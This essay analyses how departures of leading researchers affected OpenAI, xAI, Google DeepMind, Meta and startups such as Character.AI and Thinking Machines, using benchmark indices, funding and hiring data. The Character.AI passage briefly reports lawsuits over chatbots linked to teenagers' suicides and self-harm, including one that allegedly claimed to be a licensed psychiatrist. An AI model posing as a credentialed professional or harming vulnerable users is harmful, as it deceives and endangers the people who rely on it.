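OpenAI's lead over its rivals has varied much more than its output. The last column of the table gives the lead in months, based on the frontier's rate of progress at the time.

| Date | OpenAI's best model | Best rival | OpenAI's lead in points | Lead in months |
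|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant | 5.1 | 10 |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.2 | −2 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.5 | 6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | 3.1 | 3 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | −2.8 | −2 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.8 | 5 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | −0.8 | −1 |

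OpenAI led by more points on the index in April 2026 than at the end of 2023, but the whole field was moving faster, so its lead amounted to only half as many months. The early scores are also rough. For example, the index ranks Claude Instant, a cheap model, above Anthropic's flagship of the time.

The timing doesn't suggest that OpenAI lost its lead because of the 2024 departures. Anthropic first took the lead in February 2024, more than two months before Sutskever left. Between that February and the release of o1-preview six and a half months later, OpenAI had the top-scoring model on only 37 percent of days. From o1-preview until June 2026, after most of its old leadership had gone, it had the top model on 94 percent of days. This somewhat overstates its dominance, because the index has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave to few customers.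 In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its own index, at about 40 percent of the cost per task.

The 2021 departures probably hurt OpenAI's rank more, because those researchers founded Anthropic, which has since overtaken OpenAI three times. If so, competition from Anthropic hurt OpenAI more than the loss of the researchers' work.

### xAI without its founders

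Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that the last two left in March 2026. The eleven included Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer; Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining; Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team; and Jimmy Ba, co-author of Adam, a training algorithm that much of the field uses. No other frontier developer has lost so large a share of its technical leaders.

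They left over two years, but faster towards the end. Babuschkin went in August 2025. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, and Wu and Ba resigned within a day of each other the following week. More than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on xAI's Grok models then left in about three months, according to The Information. That total includes layoffs and firings. Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026) reports that at least 11 went to Meta and at least seven to Thinking Machines.

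At least one project stopped when its leader left. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, reports that xAI paused Macrohard, an agent meant to do any office job, after Toby Pohlen quit within weeks of taking charge of it. xAI continued to release Grok models.

| Model | Release | Score | Points behind the best model | Months after the frontier first reached that score |
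|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 4.1 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 149.2 | 9.4 | 8 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 8.6 | 7 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6 |

Grok 4.20 came out a week after Wu and Ba resigned, so it counts as a model built under the founders. The gap to the best model then more than doubled in two months, as the small-pool view would predict. But Grok had almost caught the leaders in July 2025, and it had already fallen 4 points behind while most of the founders were still at xAI.

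Grok's own rate of improvement hardly changed. It gained 8.5 points a year from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20, and 8.4 from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.6. The result depends on which models are compared, because Grok 4.3 Beta scored lower than Grok 4.20, which makes Grok 4.6 look like a rapid recovery. The error ranges of 4.20 and 4.3 Beta overlap, however, so the drop may not be real. The big slowdown came earlier, when xAI went from gaining 16 points in the seven months before Grok 4 to only 5 in the seven months after it. Babuschkin's exit may have contributed, but catching up with other companies is also easier than keeping pace with them at the frontier.

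The partial recovery may owe a lot to new people. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was the first model xAI trained with the coding company Cursor. xAI had already hired two people from Cursor in March, and SpaceX bought the company in August, reportedly for \$60 billion. Musk also went back through old job applications and apologised to the "many talented people" whom xAI had turned down, some without an interview. This was sensible if the large-pool view is right, but he hasn't said how many of them he hired or how they did.

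The scale view does not easily explain xAI's results. xAI's Colossus cluster has more than 200,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 7.6 times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels these estimates speculative. Grok 4 still scored 3 points lower. According to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, xAI used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. It had more chips than it could use, even while most of its founders were still there. This fits the organisational view better than the small-pool view, as does Musk's statement in March that xAI was "not built right first time around".

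The later Grok scores don't show what the remaining staff could have done with the full cluster, because SpaceX now rents much of its compute to competitors. Anthropic will pay about \$3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity it ordered, and Google's fee is \$920 million a month, according to a SpaceX filing. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these rentals now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. In August 2026 Musk renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and reportedly told staff that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark results. Grok's remaining gap may therefore partly reflect a decision to rent out chips rather than use them for Grok.

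These rentals also limit the harm to the field. Although xAI lost rank, 200,000 chips that might have sat idle are still contributing to frontier AI. Companies that expect to get more out of them than xAI did are paying billions to use them.

xAI hasn't solved its problems. In November, the head of SpaceX's AI division told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic. The same month, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that the company had laid off about 60 people who worked on generating images and video.

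### Google DeepMind and the fall in Alphabet's shares

Noam Shazeer announced on 18 June 2026 that he was leaving Google for OpenAI, where he would oversee research on model architecture. Shazeer co-wrote the transformer paper. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* describes him as one of three leaders of Google's Gemini models, with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. A day later, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic.

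The following Monday, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by more than 5 percent, according to Kahn. IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* puts the loss in market value at about \$264 billion and describes the day as the shares' worst since May 2025. The loss is nearly 100 times the \$2.7 billion Google reportedly paid in 2024 for the deal that brought back Shazeer, his co-founder and part of their startup's team.

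A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so Google could lose \$264 billion in market value without any change in what it produces, and the loss doesn't measure what the two researchers were worth. As an invented example, if investors see a 30 percent chance that Google will drop out of the AI race and lose half its value, and the resignations raise that estimate to 40 percent, the shares should fall by about 6 percent, even though no Gemini model has become worse. Investors may have thought that Shazeer and Jumper knew something about Google's prospects and were acting on it. In that case, the resignations could have lowered the share price by revealing an existing problem, even if they did no harm themselves.

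The resignations weren't the only news that day, either. Investors were already worried about the cost of Google's data centres. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also just said that AI models were turning into a commodity. If he is right, star researchers should matter less to Google's profits, yet his remark could have lowered the share price just as their resignations did. Even after the fall, the shares had roughly doubled in a year, by the figures in Asianet Newsable's *Did Google’s AI Ambitions Take A Hit Twice In A Week?*

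Google's Gemini models had been falling behind for months before the two men left. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index in November 2025 and held it for 23 days. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was 1.6 points behind the best model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, was 7.3 points behind. Flash models are smaller and cheaper than Pro models, so comparing the two exaggerates the decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still ahead of models from the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax on that index, although Kahn writes that Google's models had fallen behind theirs on various leaderboards.

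After the departures, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash in July, which was 8.3 points behind, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, which was 5.4 points behind. Google's staff must have done most of the work on both models before June, so these scores are poor evidence of how losing Shazeer affected Google. Google had also planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but the index still had no score for it by mid-August. Jumper's departure should affect Gemini even less than Shazeer's, because Jumper worked mainly on AI for science.

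Current and former employees interviewed by Kahn blamed bureaucracy and an aversion to risk. Bloomberg's sources, cited by Asianet Newsable, complained of competing internal projects and a lack of focus, especially in coding tools. Shazeer had been back at Google for almost two years, during which Gemini twice took first place and then fell behind. He was still there when it fell behind, so his absence can hardly explain the decline, even if he deserves much of the credit for the earlier success.

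### If they had stayed

Weak results may well have helped cause the departures from xAI and Google. Grok and Gemini had both fallen behind before most of these researchers left, and The Next Web says that Ba resigned amid reported tensions over demands for better models. At OpenAI, success may have caused some departures by making senior staff attractive to investors and competitors. Simply comparing each company before and after the departures is therefore misleading, because a company that loses people at its peak will often slip afterwards, and one that loses them at a low point will often recover, even if the departures have no effect.

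Unlike the studies of scientists who died suddenly, these cases have no comparison group, such as an OpenAI that kept Sutskever or an xAI that kept its founders. The other frontier developers are poor substitutes because they were hiring and losing researchers at the same time, often from or to the company in question. OpenAI, for example, lost Schulman to Anthropic and gained Shazeer from Google. Its results after 2024 show how well it did with the people who stayed and the people it hired, but nobody knows whether it would have done better under its old leaders.

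The departures did not obviously slow the field. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024, just before senior researchers began leaving OpenAI. The best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, a period that includes the moves to Meta and most of the exits from xAI. But this is a weak test of whether a few hundred researchers determine the pace of progress, because most of those who left continued doing AI research at other companies.

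The index also isn't precise enough to show a modest slowdown. OpenAI's main models improved by 11.8 points a year between o1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the errors in the two scores are independent, that rate has a margin of error of about ±2 points a year. The scores would therefore look much the same even if losing its leaders had slowed OpenAI by a tenth.

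## Star-founded startups and the authors of the transformer paper

Researchers who leave a frontier developer often start a company instead of joining a rival. A startup tests their ability more directly, because they can't rely on chips, code and colleagues that somebody else assembled. But failed companies are easy to forget, and a successful one makes its founders look like stars. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) lists eight authors, who are a useful group to follow because the list includes those whose companies failed.

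"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, all of whom left Google. Seven of them appeared together at an Nvidia conference in March 2024. At the time, VentureBeat listed seven of the eight as company founders and the other, Łukasz Kaiser, as an OpenAI employee.

| Author | Went to | Aim of the venture | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | Character.AI (2021) | Chatbots built on its own large models | Company bankrupt; Shazeer at OpenAI |
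| Aidan Gomez | Cohere (2019) | Language models for businesses | Merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha |
| Ashish Vaswani | Adept (2022), then Essential AI (2023) | Models that operate software, then business tools and open models | At Nvidia since June 2026 |
| Niki Parmar | Adept, then Essential AI | The same | Joined Anthropic in December 2024 |
| Llion Jones | Sakana AI (2023) | Research inspired by evolution, in Tokyo | Investors valued it at about \$2.65 billion in late 2025 |
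| Jakob Uszkoreit | Inceptive (2021) | RNA medicines designed with AI | Still running it in 2024 |
| Illia Polosukhin | NEAR (2017) | Programs that write programs, then a blockchain | Still with it in 2024 |
| Łukasz Kaiser | OpenAI (2021) | None | Among the leaders OpenAI credits for o1 |

Only Shazeer, Gomez, Vaswani and Parmar founded companies whose main work was training large language models, and none of those companies ever had the best model. Adept, which Vaswani and Parmar started with David Luan, raised \$415 million, according to BTW Media. In June 2024 Amazon hired most of its employees and paid about \$330 million to license its technology. According to OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024), that fee and Adept's remaining cash were enough to pay back its investors. Vaswani and Parmar had already left to found Essential AI, whose best-known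 model, Rnj-1, has 8 billion weights, very few by frontier standards. In June 2026 the reporter Sharon Goldman (2026) posted that Vaswani and several colleagues had joined the Nvidia team that builds the Nemotron open models. She named trouble raising money as one possible reason.

Gomez was an intern when he worked on the paper. Observer's *Aidan Gomez’s Cohere Acquires Germany’s Aleph Alpha in Sovereign A.I. Push* (2026) says Cohere makes secure tools for companies rather than consumers, and counts McKinsey and the Royal Bank of Canada among its customers. It now sells "sovereign AI", which governments and companies can run under their own control. Soltys's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported the final merger terms in September 2026, by which time the two companies together had more than 1,000 staff and a valuation of about \$20 billion. ITPro's *No government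 or enterprise should have to choose* gives the same figures. According to Inc. Russia, Cohere's recurring revenue was \$240 million a year at the end of 2025, and Aleph Alpha had tried to compete with its own large models before it turned to helping customers use AI. Cohere is a success by most business standards, but it is weak evidence of whether Gomez could have led the frontier, because he mostly didn't try.

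Kaiser did not found a startup, but he may have had the most direct influence of the eight on later frontier models. He had OpenAI's compute and colleagues, so his career fits the scale and organisational views. A supporter of the small-pool view could answer that OpenAI reached reasoning models first because it employed people like him. None of the eight has replaced the transformer, although Gomez said at the Nvidia event that the world needed something better. Eight people are too few to prove much, but their careers suggest that the people who had the last big idea will not necessarily have the next one.

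### Character.AI

Shazeer joined Google in 2000, according to Quartz. His co-founder, Daniel De Freitas, had led Google's work on the early chatbots Meena and LaMDA, and the two left in 2021 because Google was unwilling to release a chatbot. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* describes the company they planned as a competitor to OpenAI that would develop "personalized superintelligence". Character.AI raised \$193 million and took what The Decoder calls a "full-stack" approach, in which its staff pretrained the models, adapted them for conversation and built a worldwide audience. Users talked to fictional characters and to characters based on real people.

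In August 2024 Google paid for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology and hired both founders and some of the researchers. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the deal cost about \$2.7 billion and required Shazeer to return to Google. OODA Loop puts the licence fee at \$2 billion and says the companies had considered an ordinary acquisition but expected regulators to block it.

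Most of the \$2.7 billion often called the price of Shazeer went to buying out shareholders. Investors received \$88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round, which had valued the company at \$1 billion. That implies about \$2.5 billion for the whole company, close to the reported total. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told the Journal that Shazeer was clearly great in his field, but wondered whether he was 20 times as good as other people. Besides Shazeer, Google got the licence, De Freitas and the other researchers. If the whole sum is counted against Shazeer's time alone, it comes to over \$120 million for each of the 22 months he stayed at Google.

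Most of Character.AI's employees stayed, but the company stopped developing its own models and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. As the small-pool view predicts, it gave up pretraining as soon as the people who led that work were gone, even though it still had its code, data and trained models. But the company said it switched because good pretrained models had become widely available. A chatbot company that can download one free might sensibly stop training its own even with Shazeer in charge.

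Families then sued Character.AI after teenagers who had used its chatbots died by suicide or harmed themselves, and Fortune (2026) reported on a settlement between the families, the company and Google in January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants alongside the company, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. In October the company filed for bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney had agreed to pay \$20 million to license its intellectual property. Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, reports that by December the company was asking a court to approve two sales worth \$44.7 million in total, which several state attorneys general opposed.

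That is about a sixtieth of what Google had reportedly paid two years earlier. The difference doesn't measure the value of the people who left, because Google already had a licence, the lawsuits deterred buyers or at least lowered their offers, and the founders had built the product the families were suing over.

### Startups that aimed at the frontier

The table lists the model that brought each company closest to the frontier, which isn't always its newest. The early figures come mostly from company announcements and press reports from the time.

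| Company, year and founders' background | Money | Compute | Staff | Model | Distance from the frontier at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021: OpenAI | About \$700 million by 2022, many billions since | Google and Amazon | About 160 in mid-2023 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | None: it took the lead |
| Inflection, 2022: DeepMind and LinkedIn | \$1.3 billion in its main funding round | A planned 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips | About 70 in early 2024 | Inflection-2.5, March 2024 | Just short of the year-old GPT-4, in its own tests |
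| Mistral, 2023: DeepMind and Meta | €3 billion in September 2026 alone | Rented at first; now building data centres | A few dozen in early 2024 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | Behind the 11-month-old GPT-4, in its own tests |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024: OpenAI and others | About \$3 billion | Google's AI chips | About 20 in early 2025 | None by January 2026 | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines, 2025: mostly OpenAI | \$2 billion in 2025 | Nvidia GB300 systems | About 200 in July 2026 | Inkling, July 2026 | Probably more than six months |
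| Ineffable Intelligence, 2025: DeepMind | Reportedly sought \$1 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None known | Unknown |

Inflection, founded by Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, succeeded technically but failed as a business. It claimed that Inflection-2.5 reached more than 94 percent of GPT-4's average score with 40 percent of the training compute. If that was roughly true, about 70 people had almost matched the best model of the previous year within two years of starting. Less than two weeks after the release, Microsoft hired nearly all of them and paid about \$650 million, mostly for a licence. Inflection had a free, friendly chatbot and almost no revenue. It evidently had enough skilled people to train a good model but could not pay for a much bigger one.

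Mistral's founders also had the right experience. Arthur Mensch had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on the first Llama at Meta. They released Mistral Large ten months after founding the company. It scored 81 percent on a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4. Mistral has grown since then mainly by selling to European customers who want control over their AI. Soltys reports that its September 2026 funding valued the company at €21 billion, and Observer mentions about \$1.4 billion for data centres in Sweden.

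Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of investors betting on a star researcher. It raised \$1 billion at a \$5 billion valuation within its first year, and investors valued it at \$32 billion in April 2025, although it had no product, according to Verdict. The company says its first product will be safe superintelligence itself, so its lack of releases isn't a failure by its own standards, but outsiders can't tell whether Sutskever's team is ahead of the frontier or far behind it.

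Thinking Machines is easier to judge. Mira Murati's recruits from OpenAI included John Schulman as chief scientist and Barret Zoph as technology chief. The company's first product, Tinker, helps customers fine-tune existing models. Its own first model came 17 months after its founding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model that uses 41 billion of its 975 billion weights for each token and that trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining therefore took

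$$6\times(41\times10^{9})\times(45\times10^{12})\approx1.1\times10^{25}$$

operations, about a tenth to a fiftieth of the range for GPT-4.5 that follows from Epoch AI's chip estimates.

The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reports that Inkling scored 41 on Artificial Analysis' index, 3 points above the best earlier American open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, but below the best Chinese ones. The top Chinese open model of June had roughly equalled a six-month-old OpenAI model overall, so Inkling was probably more than six months behind OpenAI. It did better as an agent. On a test of office work, its rating was 48 points above that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, so it should win about 57 percent of direct comparisons. Thinking Machines admitted that Inkling wasn't the strongest model available and promoted it as one that customers could adapt.

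Thinking Machines Lab was founded by OpenAI veterans, but it still used distillation from a Chinese competitor's model. Financial Express' *Thinking Machine Labs reveals Inkling* reports that part of the early post-training data came from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, before the lab moved to large-scale reinforcement learning.

Thinking Machines lost four co-founders in less than a year. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, reportedly after Meta had failed to buy the company. Zoph and Luke Metz left for OpenAI in January 2026. Lilian Weng left in the summer and said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health, according to Axios. The company kept training models. Inkling came out six months after Zoph and Metz left, and in November *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026) reported a second-generation small model and talks at a valuation of 260 billion, presumably in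 yuan, or somewhat under \$40 billion. A year earlier, Thinking Machines had been seeking a valuation of \$50 billion. The departures may have slowed the company, but its limited compute is enough to explain why Inkling is behind the frontier.

The newest companies tend to avoid competing directly with the leading ones. David Silver, who led development of the Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue systems that learn from their own experience, an approach he had advocated with Rich Sutton. Yann LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which works on world models, systems that learn to simulate their physical surroundings. If either company succeeds, the field will gain an idea that the leading companies were neglecting. Language benchmarks would be a poor measure of their progress.

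Other startups have formed close ties with Nvidia, which sells the chips they need. In March 2026, Nvidia announced a coalition in which Mistral, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI and others would pool expertise, data and compute to build an open model (NVIDIA, 2026). In August it reportedly agreed to pay \$6 billion to license the model-building software of Poolside, a coding startup, and hire 109 of its staff (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). That would be \$55 million a person if none of the money were for the software. By October Nvidia was reportedly in early talks to buy Reflection, hire its staff or add to its \$800 million stake (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*). Buyers clearly value teams that have trained large models, but those teams seem to find it hard to stay independent without another company's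 chips.

### What separates Anthropic

Anthropic is the only one of these companies to have overtaken the leading developers. Its founders left OpenAI together, and they included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, whose work on scaling laws let them estimate how much more compute should improve a model. But leaving together can't be the whole explanation, since Murati's group did the same. Anthropic is more distinctive in having kept all its founders for at least its first four years. Thinking Machines lost four founders in one year, and three of the five founders of the French startup H Company left after it had raised \$220 million.

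Still, founders have less reason to leave a company that is doing well. Anthropic's founders also didn't face the kind of offers that became common in 2025, when Meta tried and failed to buy Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, then hired Tulloch from the first and Daniel Gross, the chief executive, from the second. Anthropic's founders might have gone their separate ways if they had started the company four years later.

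Starting early also meant a slower frontier to catch. If a newcomer is $g$ points behind on Epoch AI's index and improves by $r$ points a year while the frontier improves by $f$, it catches up after

$$t=\frac{g}{r-f}$$

years. Suppose that it starts 20 points behind and improves by 16 a year. At the frontier's old pace of 6 points a year, it needs two years, but at the pace since September 2024, which is 14 points, it needs ten. The constant rate is unrealistic, since xAI gained 16 points in seven months when it had enough chips and was still behind. And Cohere started two years before Anthropic, so an early start was no guarantee either.

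Compute partnerships probably matter more for staying at the frontier than for getting near it. Google began investing in Anthropic and supplying it with chips around the start of 2023, and Amazon committed up to \$4 billion that September. But Anthropic had already trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022. Inflection had plenty of chips and powerful backers, including Microsoft and Nvidia, but they didn't save it. Rapid hiring explains even less. Thinking Machines had about 200 people after 17 months, more than Anthropic had after two and a half years.

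The clearest later difference is revenue. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to about \$100 million in 2023, then to about \$1 billion in 2024 and \$9 to \$10 billion in 2025. The last figure is roughly 40 times Cohere's. Good models brought in customers, who paid for the compute to train better ones. Larger companies took in Inflection, Adept and Character.AI before those startups could start such a cycle. But revenue can't explain how Anthropic made its first good model. The founders' experience seems the most likely reason for that.

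Anthropic was also lucky. Of the \$580 million it raised in the spring of 2022, about \$500 million came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and his associates. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. If Anthropic had looked for the money seven months later, it would have needed other investors, most of whom had not yet noticed language models.

One success is too little evidence to choose between these explanations. Counting xAI, about a dozen well-known startups have tried to build leading models. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of taking the lead, the probability that at least one would do so is $1-0.9^{12}$, or 72 percent. We would then look for something special about the winner, even if it had won by chance. The dozen also leaves out startups that failed before anybody noticed them, so a startup's real chance of success may be lower.

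Some of the others may need more time. Anthropic reached the top of the index about three years after its founding. Safe Superintelligence will be three years old in mid-2027 and Thinking Machines in early 2028.

These startups also kept some very experienced people away from the largest clusters, which could have slowed the field. Suppose that the 20 or so people who left OpenAI for Murati's company were all among the 150 whom Luan would trust with a giant compute budget, and that progress is proportional to how many of the 150 work at the frontier. Then the best score should have risen by about 12 points a year instead of 14 while they were building the company. No such slowdown is visible, but the index is too imprecise to rule it out.

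## Google's slow start and Meta's hiring spree

Most of the startups founded by star researchers couldn't afford enough chips to stay near the frontier. Google and Meta could, and both employed hundreds of excellent researchers. Yet OpenAI, a far smaller company, released a popular chatbot before Google did, and the models Meta released in April 2025 were widely seen as disappointing. Both companies have since recovered, but they changed so much at once that it is hard to tell which change worked.

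### Google's research and Google's products

Google was quick to use the transformer in its existing products. By October 2019, its search engine was using BERT, a transformer model, to interpret queries. The company was much slower to release a chatbot to the public.

| Date | What Google had built | What outsiders could use |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights | Nothing |
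| May 2021 | LaMDA, Meena's larger successor | Nothing |
| April 2022 | PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights | Nothing |
| August 2022 | A newer version of LaMDA | A test app with a waiting list |
| March 2023 | A smaller version of LaMDA | Bard, nearly four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | The middle version, in Bard; the largest followed in February 2024 |

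Google's research was not slow in the years before ChatGPT. Adiwardana and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether replies from Google's chatbot Meena made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79 percent on the two measures, compared with 56 percent for the best existing chatbots and 86 percent for humans. Google's language model LaMDA took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations to train, slightly more than GPT-3, and PaLM, a later one, took about eight times as many as GPT-3. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with human feedback, much as OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

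Google did fall behind in research after that. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google announced nothing comparable until December. This delay followed an earlier one, the 22 months between presenting LaMDA and opening Bard, when Google already had a working chatbot. The two delays may have different explanations.

### Why Google waited

Fear for Google's reputation is the best-documented reason for the first delay. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2023 that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had wanted to show their chatbot to the public and later to build it into Google's voice assistant. Executives refused, citing the company's principles on safety and fairness. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, according to CNBC, Google's research chief Jeff Dean told staff that the company had more reputation to lose and was moving "more conservatively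 than a small startup". Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford in December 2025 that Google had been too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things. The fear was reasonable, since Alphabet lost about \$100 billion in market value in a day when an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope in February 2023.

Many outsiders suspect that Google moved slowly to protect its search revenue, and it had a motive to do so, but there is little direct evidence that this motive affected its decisions. Search advertising brought in \$162 billion in 2022, 57 percent of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that a chatbot exchange probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Dean told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that Google had judged chatbots by the standards of a search engine, which should get its facts right,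 and hadn't appreciated how useful they could be for things nobody would ask a search engine. On his account, search slowed Google by shaping how its managers thought, though an executive has reason to prefer that explanation to one about guarding revenue.

Neither reason explains why Google had no match for GPT-4. David Luan ran Google's language model work for about a year after leaving OpenAI. He told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that while OpenAI was building GPT-3, he had worried every day that Google would get there first, since it had the compute and the inventors. At Google he learned that it hadn't done so because researchers received credits to exchange for chips, and anyone who wanted to train a very large model had to persuade about 20 colleagues to stop their own work. If 20 groups share a cluster equally, a run that would take a month on the whole cluster takes 20 months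 on one group's share.

Luan's account is favorable to OpenAI, but Dean described the same fault from inside Google. He recalled on the same podcast in 2026 that he had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to split Google's chips, best people and best ideas among separate efforts at Google Brain, the rest of Google Research and DeepMind. Dean had led much of that research himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

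Google's slow start fits neither the small-pool view nor the scale view well. Google had more of the few hundred researchers than anyone, and more compute, but spread both too thinly. OpenAI had less of each and concentrated them on one bet. A supporter of the small-pool view can attribute OpenAI's advantage to a handful of leaders with the judgement to make that bet, but Shazeer had shown the same judgement at Google. He had wanted to train enormous models there for years but lacked authority over the chips.

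### What Gemini's recovery shows

In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, and the two labs put their people and chips into one model. Gemini 1.0 followed eight months later, which is not much longer than a company needs to prepare and train a model of that size, so the merger seems to have quickly ended the split in compute between the labs. Gemini didn't pull clearly ahead of its rivals until 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro led LMArena, a ranking based on blind votes by users.

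Brin's return probably mattered more for his authority than for his research. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was in the office several days a week by mid-2023, and Google's Gemini report lists him as a core contributor. On the All-In podcast in 2025, he said he had discovered that Google's engineers were not allowed to write code with Gemini. He argued with the people responsible and eventually took the matter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. If it took a founder to remove a rule like that, Google's approval process was still slow some time after the merger.

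Google rehired former staff too late for them to have started its recovery. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read about a million tokens at once, came out in February 2024, six months before Google paid to bring Shazeer back. He and other returning staff may well have helped with the models of 2025. Google told CNBC that about a fifth of the AI software engineers it hired that year were former employees. But Alphabet's capital spending also rose from \$32 billion in 2023 to \$91 billion in 2025, and much of that paid for AI data centres, so nobody outside Google can separate the effect of the people from that of the chips.

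By November 2025, Google was no longer slow to put new models into products. *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained* (Smith, 2025) describes Google releasing Gemini 3 across all its products at once, whereas it had taken almost two years to release a public chatbot based on LaMDA.

Google's rank has still swung widely since then. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the model led by four points in February 2026, at less than half the cost of its rivals. By the summer, the forecasting company FutureSearch found Google's best models about 15 points behind the leaders. In October, Google DeepMind published a comparison in which its new Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on the same index, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a further small gain with Gemini 4 Neon.

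The merger and the founder's return can't explain these swings, because neither changed during that year. Release timing explains more, since Google released only its smaller Flash models between February and late September. Google regained the lead about four months after Shazeer left, so losing him at least didn't stop the next generation of models, though his colleagues had presumably begun them while he was still there.

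### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta, by contrast, had released models freely, but its latest ones were poor. In April 2025 it claimed that Llama 4 Maverick, the mid-sized model in a new family, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks. Independent testers found it mediocre. Williams (2026) recounts in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that Meta had tuned special versions for prominent benchmarks, reported their scores, and then released different models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Meta never released Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

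A shortage of chips doesn't explain the failure. Mark Zuckerberg had told investors in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a bigger cluster than any he had seen a rival report. The loss of researchers is a more likely cause. Business Insider found in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 researchers named on the first Llama paper had left Meta, several of them for Mistral. But Mistral's founders left in 2023, and Meta built the well-regarded Llama 3 without them, so their departure can't fully explain the failure.

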